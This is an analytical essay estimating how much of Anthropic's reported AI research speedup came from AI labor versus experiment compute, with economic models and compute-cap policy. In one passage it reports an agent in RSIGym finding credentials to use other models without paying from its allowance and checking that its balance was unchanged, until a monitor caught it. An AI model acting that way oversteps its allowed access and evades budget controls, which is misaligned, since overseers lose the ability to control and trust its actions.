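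*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that faster chips did not raise the review scores of an AI agent's papers. When OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research tasks on eight H100s instead of older A6000 chips, its papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments rather than by compute. That may be right, but the paper also found that its automated reviewers scored AI-written papers too highly, so the scores may not reflect improvements in the experiments.

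Some agents could not use parallel compute effectively. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents that could launch several training runs at once spent their time dealing with coordination failures and did worse than agents that ran their experiments one at a time.

In *Scaling autoresearch*, an experiment by SkyPilot, which sells tools for managing GPUs, a single agent used 16 GPUs. It ran about nine times as many experiments per hour as it could have on one GPU, and reached its best loss in a ninth of the time a simulated one-GPU agent took. Because the one-GPU agent was simulated, that speedup mostly reflects the difference in the number of experiments. The agent's own results over time are more informative. Its first 200 experiments produced three quarters of the total improvement, the next 500 produced nearly all the rest, and the last 200 produced almost nothing.

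None of these studies varies compute cleanly. Meta added a worker with every GPU, longer runs gave agents more time to think as well as more experiments, and the agents in *RSIGym* left money unspent. The studies agree fairly well that an agent's first experiments are much more useful than its later ones, and that a better model can achieve more with far less compute. Neither finding gives a value for σ. Diminishing returns on one small problem are also a poor guide to returns in a laboratory that can move its chips to a different problem when it exhausts the first.

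### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese models have nevertheless stayed a fairly constant distance behind American ones on Epoch's index of capabilities. If the Chinese companies relied on improvements found elsewhere, this is weaker evidence of what research on a small budget can achieve.

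Laboratories with little compute have made some advances. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, a more economical form of attention, and GRPO, a method for reinforcement learning. Having little compute may also encourage laboratories to try risky ideas for saving it, because a failed attempt wastes less compute when training runs are small. But most of the best-known advances, including the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have more compute. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect laboratories with less compute to discover things faster and thinks the opposite more likely.

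The companies also differ in pay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, and the richer companies can hire away anyone who does well. If those with more compute also have better researchers, comparing the companies' discoveries will overstate the importance of compute.

Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a more speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. A company that knows a method works can skip many of the failed experiments, but not all of them, as the research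 budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai show. Richer laboratories also benefit from published ideas and from employees who leave their competitors, so copying alone does not close the gap between richer and poorer laboratories.

Distillation helps the followers more. In the loose sense common in the industry, this means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can distill R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reckons that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The method has limits, as smaller models keep less of what R1 can do:

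| Model | Active parameters | Score on GPQA Diamond, a science exam |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 33.8% |

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a severalfold difference in compute across a broad range of skills, but not a tenfold one. These savings depend on someone else having trained the stronger model, so they don't show how fast the whole field would advance if every laboratory had a tenth of the compute.

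Either copying or independent research could produce a constant lag between laboratories. Suppose λ and β both equal 1 in the research equation, algorithms improve threefold a year, and one laboratory has the same staff as another but a tenth of its experiment compute. If both laboratories grow at the same rates, then with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, the smaller one's algorithms would settle at about 1/2.8 of its rival's efficiency. That is a lag of 11 months, and it would last as long as the growth rates stayed equal. The observed lag is therefore compatible with compute mattering a good deal.

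### What researchers expected from abundant labor

Rich and poor laboratories differ mostly in compute, whereas automated research would provide far more labor for each chip. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine such a scenario, and published the results in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In the scenario, their company would have 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing as before, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

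They expected AI to progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

That range excludes very little. In the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labor gives a twofold speedup if ρ is −1, a much tighter limit than in manufacturing, and a 20-fold speedup if ρ is about −0.07, close to Cobb-Douglas. The case for a ceiling is even weaker if 30 copies are worth less than 30 people. Raising the number of copies to the power 0.6 reduces the labor multiple to about 230, and even Cobb-Douglas then gives only a 15-fold speedup. The most optimistic answer would then require labor to be a better substitute for compute than Cobb-Douglas assumes.

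The researchers' reasons are more useful than their numbers. Many of their ideas for getting more from the same chips match Davidson's: running smaller experiments, stopping experiments early, improving prompts and tools, and using training data written by AI. They also thought abundant labor would make it possible to monitor every experiment constantly and catch subtle mistakes, including designing an experiment that answers the wrong question.

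They disagreed about how much this would help. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much they could improve. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better choices could matter a great deal. Small experiments would probably gain most, because writing the code often takes longer than running them. Large ones would probably gain less, because researchers have usually fixed the bugs at smaller scales already.

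Forethought sampled only five people, all from its own network, and thinks they represent those who expect fast progress. But tests in 2026 have begun to measure some of these savings. *ComputeWise* (2026) replays recorded training runs on a simulated GPU, and found that eight leading models used only 52% of their GPU time for work that the answer needed. In one example, an agent kept its GPUs busy 93% of the time but took 19 hours to reach a correct answer that a careful engineer would have reached in 4. On average, removing all the waste would help almost as much as doubling the number of GPUs.

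Good judgment can save a similar amount of compute. In *TasteVal*, 24 human experts and 20 AI models designed experiments for the same coding agent to run, with at most 40 H100-hours per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the models have mainly become faster at reaching a given result rather than reaching much better results.

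The tasks give fast, clear feedback, and each researcher had one GPU and ran one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2.3 on these tasks means finishing in less than half the time on the same chip, which is different from matching a lab with 2.3 times as many chips.

### Randomizing the budget

Ho and Whitfill proposed a more direct test in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which an experimenter would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each improved the software. Random assignment would prevent the most talented researchers from ending up with the most compute, a problem that spoils comparisons between companies. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as the rest, compute would be less of a bottleneck than many people fear.

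Ho and Whitfill proposed two other kinds of experiment. One would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The other would control the data and the algorithms separately, to find out how much of software progress comes from better data. They warn that a proper test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the plan was feasible, and suggested instead studying what stops AI from doing real research tasks.

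Gundlach and colleagues have since begun one of these other experiments with small training runs, and Patel and Han have begun the other by comparing datasets. Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigns compute budgets to human researchers. The closest studies, by Meta and by Meng and colleagues, tested agents instead. The experimenters set the agents' budgets but tried only a few levels.

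Agents may not keep to their budget. In one *RSIGym* run, Opus 5 found login credentials that let it use other AI models without paying from its allowance, and confirmed that its balance did not change. A monitoring agent noticed, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it. The requests were worth only six cents, but a few undetected cases like this could ruin a comparison between budgets.

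A large company could afford this experiment. Testing every pairing of five compute budgets and five labor budgets, with ten runs of each, would take 250 runs. At METR's maximum of $10,000 a run, that would cost $2.5 million, or about 0.03% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. The results would apply only to problems as small as the speedrun. Checking one successful idea in a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost another $2.8 million.

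## How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from compute

In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders measure how fast it was improving its models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Three weeks later, Tadepalli argued that much of that 80% should be credited to the chips on which Anthropic tests its ideas.

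### What METR measured

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

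The main public evidence is AECI, a benchmark score that is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

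When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make its later pace look more impressive than it was. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

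Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has become about twice as fast, though it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The team was not unanimous. Readers also cannot check some of the evidence behind this judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers accelerate.

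The 80% figure is a subjective estimate for October 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less specific about experiment compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's essay, reports that METR's only other statement about research compute is that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. This is a forecast about supply, so it leaves open how much experiment compute grew over the past year and how much that growth helped.

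The interviews suggest that researchers were running many more experiments. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. A third felt limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. METR might have learned a little more from a planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

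### From twice the pace to ten times the labor

If AI doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Larger training runs also contribute to progress. If those kept growing at their old rate, algorithms had to make up the whole difference:

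speedup of algorithmic progress = 1 + (overall speedup − 1) ÷ algorithms' share of progress

Greenblatt estimates that algorithms account for two thirds of progress. If so, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, or 3 times as fast if their share is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Cotra models algorithmic progress as a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so labor has an exponent of a half. To make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra compute, AI therefore has to multiply labor by 4 to 9, the square of the speedup.

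This is the speedup needed at the start. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so labor has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Suppose the efficiency of algorithms was tripling every year and then began to grow 2.5 times as fast. After six months, algorithms would be 2.3 times as efficient as on the old path. If β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.25, the labor needed would have risen from 6.3 times the old path to 9.4 times. Cotra guesses that the speedup must now be around tenfold, with a wide margin either way. A β of 1 would put it at 33, so a figure near 10 assumes that ideas get harder to find fairly slowly.

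The weight on experiment compute matters at least as much. This table shows how many times labor has to multiply at the start, with experiment compute on its old path:

| Weight on experiment compute | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.45 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5, with ρ = −0.4 | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |

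So if experiments are a serious bottleneck, either AI is helping Anthropic's researchers enormously or something besides labor has changed.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, since people voted with emoji reactions.

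Other evidence gives lower figures. In a July 2026 research note, METR's Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI sped up nothing else, eight times the code implies about 2.8 times the research labor. Kwa showed that this result is nearly the same whether coding and other research work are complements or substitutes. His central estimate was lower, at 2.5 times, because AI tends to write longer code and people now produce programs they would once not have bothered with. On Greenblatt's weights, even 2.8 times the labor makes algorithms improve only 1.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Later models and help with tasks other than coding could have closed the gap by October, but so could more experiment compute.

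METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured labor more directly. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave each either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 was already a capable assistant, so the speedup compared with no AI would be larger. But this was a single task with a clear measure of success, which much of a researcher's work lacks.

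### Why faster researchers would need more chips

Cotra's calculation holds experiment compute to its old path, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to leave that path. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, research effort in Greenblatt's version is

R = (K × L)^0.55 × E^0.45

The gain from one more chip is then proportional to (K × L ÷ E)^0.55. When AI raises K, each additional chip becomes more valuable because researchers have more ideas to test. If chips cost the same as before, the laboratory should keep adding them until E has also grown K-fold, when the gain from one more chip is back to its original level. Research effort will then also have grown K-fold, with a factor of K^0.55 coming from AI and a factor of K^0.45 from compute.

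On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, so AI accounts for 44% of the total and compute for 36%. The remaining 20% comes from other causes. According to Barlark, Tadepalli concedes that this remaining 20% is messy.

The argument also changes the estimate of how much AI is helping. With Greenblatt's weights, AI has to multiply labor by 5.3 to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast if compute stays the same. If experiment compute grows in proportion to labor, 2.5 times the labor is enough, which is about what Kwa found.

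Experiment compute grows K-fold only if the laboratory is willing and able to spend more on research in total. If its research budget were fixed, it would not buy more chips when its researchers sped up, because in a Cobb-Douglas function the best split between salaries and compute does not depend on K. Anthropic has clearly been willing to spend more, but how much its experiment compute grows depends on chip prices and how quickly it can get chips.

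### Rising costs and slow adjustment

Tadepalli recognizes that extra chips probably do get more expensive. Anthropic has to outbid other renters for them, or take them away from final training runs and paying customers. If each doubling of experiment compute multiplies the cost of the next chip by c, AI's part of the gain that it shares with compute is

AI's part = (0.55 + log₂ c) ÷ (1 + log₂ c)

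Barlark reports that in Tadepalli's calculation AI accounts for 80% only if c is about 2.5. That is correct for AI's part of the shared gain, which the formula puts at 81% when c = 2.5. But the headline figure of 44% is a share of the whole acceleration, including the fifth that has other causes. AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 64% at c = 2.5.

The same distinction applies to the objection that Anthropic may have been slow to move its chips. For AI to get 80% of the shared gain, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment, measured in logarithms. The table puts both objections on both scales:

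| Assumption | AI's part of the shared gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips cost the same, full adjustment | 55% | 44% |
| Chip cost up 1.5 times with each doubling | 72% | 57% |
| Chip cost up 2.5 times with each doubling | 81% | 64% |
| Chip cost up 4 times with each doubling | 85% | 68% |
| Chips cost the same, half the adjustment | 71% | 57% |
| Chips cost the same, a third of the adjustment | 79% | 63% |
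| No extra compute | 100% | 80% |

Even modest frictions in buying chips therefore raise AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration above half. Tadepalli's claim that the share is below 50% holds only if additional chips cost little more than before and Anthropic bought nearly as many as it wanted.

If labor and experiments are complements, AI accounts for less of the acceleration, because faster researchers achieve less without more chips. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 75% in this case, even when the cost of chips quadruples with each doubling. That seems about right for a large speedup. With ρ = −0.4 and five times the labor, AI alone would produce 76% of the shared gain, compared with 85% in the Cobb-Douglas case.

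AI's share of the acceleration depends on the weights given to labor and compute. A 90–10 split between labor and compute would put that share at 72%. Tadepalli considers such a split implausible because budgets are a rough guide to the weights, and Epoch AI estimates that laboratories spend less on staff than on research compute. This is a good reason to doubt the split. If anything, Anthropic's 2025 budget suggests a labor weight nearer 0.4, which would reduce AI's share to about a third.

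Tadepalli would also be "shocked" if leading laboratories did not constantly reconsider how they allocate compute. OpenAI's rapid reassignment of chips in August supports this. But a laboratory can reassign its chips and still not have enough. For most of 2026 demand for chips exceeded supply, and Anthropic's true cost for an extra research chip included the revenue from any customer it had to turn away, which market rents leave out.

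### Whether Anthropic bought that many chips

Comparing Anthropic's compute spending with its earlier trend gives a rough test of how much compute contributed to its acceleration. That spending had been growing roughly fourfold a year and reached about $6.8 billion in 2025. At that rate, Anthropic would have spent about $8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion, about a quarter more.

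Tadepalli's model requires a much larger increase in research compute. Research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, so it would have taken about $5 billion that quarter if the earlier trend had continued. If algorithms were improving 2.5 times as fast and research compute had grown in step with labor, research compute would have cost about $12 billion, more than the company spent on all its compute. Counting only the 80% of the speedup that METR attributes to AI lowers the figure to $10 billion, which would have left no compute for serving customers.

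If research compute was a quarter above its old path, the extra compute accounts for about a tenth of the faster algorithmic progress. If research also took 70% of compute by then instead of 60%, the extra compute accounts for nearly a fifth. In either case, Anthropic would have made less than a third of the adjustment that is optimal in the model. An optimizing company might do the same if chips were scarce.

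This test has weaknesses. The spending figures come from different sources that may not count the same things, and the 2025 figures are uncertain. Anthropic may also have moved compute within its research budget, from failed or oversized training runs to experiments. And the required increase would be smaller if the acceleration was smaller than METR thinks. With an overall speedup of 1.4, research compute growing in step with labor would have cost about $8 billion in the quarter, which is high but possible. A better test would need to know how much Anthropic's experiment compute grew before and after October 2025, which the public version of METR's assessment does not include.

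### Who gets credit for compute bought because of AI

Suppose Anthropic bought many more chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test. Without AI, it would not have bought the extra chips or run the extra experiments, so the whole gain would have disappeared. By that standard, METR is right to credit AI with all of it. But much of the gain would also have disappeared if Anthropic had had the AI without the extra chips.

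If a laboratory has 2.5 times the labor and 2.5 times the experiment compute, its algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. With only the extra labor they would improve 1.66 times as fast, and with only the extra compute, 1.51 times. Part of the gain appears only when the laboratory has both, and no calculation can show whether labor or compute is responsible for that part. Tadepalli uses logarithms to divide it between the two, but that way of dividing it is a convention.

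Barlark's most charitable reading of METR's estimate is that METR credited AI with the effects of extra research compute because the compute became useful only once AI arrived. That would explain how METR could know about a large increase in research compute and still arrive at 80%. METR may instead have seen a small increase, which would fit the spending figures better.

Anthropic would probably have bought some of the chips, and could have run more experiments, even if Claude had never helped its researchers. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute. Because that revenue came from selling AI, AI paid for the chips in a loose sense, but through sales rather than by speeding up research.

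Forecasts of further acceleration depend on how much of Anthropic's speedup came from compute. If it came mostly from labor, better models can speed up research again without many more chips, at least until experiments become a bottleneck. If it also took a large increase in research compute, repeating it requires another large increase, and Anthropic is already competing hard for chips.

### What this means for limits on research compute

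One of Anthropic's own commitments depends on what caused its acceleration. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed a related early warning threshold.

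If AI accounted for only 44% of a doubling, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.4 times the old rate, well short of the threshold. But rapid progress is equally dangerous whichever input causes it. A rule that excludes compute bought to keep up with AI researchers would miss part of the process it was written to detect.

Tadepalli concludes that if compute played a large role, governments have a stronger case for restricting research compute. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes capping both research and training compute. How much a cap would have slowed research over the past year depends on which account is right. If labor and experiment compute both grew 2.5-fold and together caused the doubling, holding experiment compute to its old path would have cut the overall speedup from 2 to about 1.4. If AI caused the whole doubling and experiment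 compute stayed on its old path, the same cap would have changed nothing, because Anthropic never exceeded it.

A tighter cap on research compute would slow research whichever account of the earlier acceleration is right. On Greenblatt's weights, halving a laboratory's experiment compute immediately slows algorithmic progress by 27%. If ρ is −0.4 and AI has already multiplied labor elevenfold, the slowdown is about 40%. The size of the effect depends on how much experiments matter now, so a cap could work even if METR is entirely right about the 80%.

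A rule on research compute that counted only experiments would encourage laboratories to move chips to automated researchers, which can partly make up for missing experiments by thinking more. If the rule also counted the chips running automated researchers, it would become more effective as automation advanced, because halving all the research chips of a fully automated laboratory roughly halves its research effort, whatever the elasticity of substitution between experiments and thinking.

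A limit on final training runs alone looks weaker. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so such a limit would not remove the cause. It could even help research by freeing chips for experiments and by letting smaller experiments be near the frontier scale.
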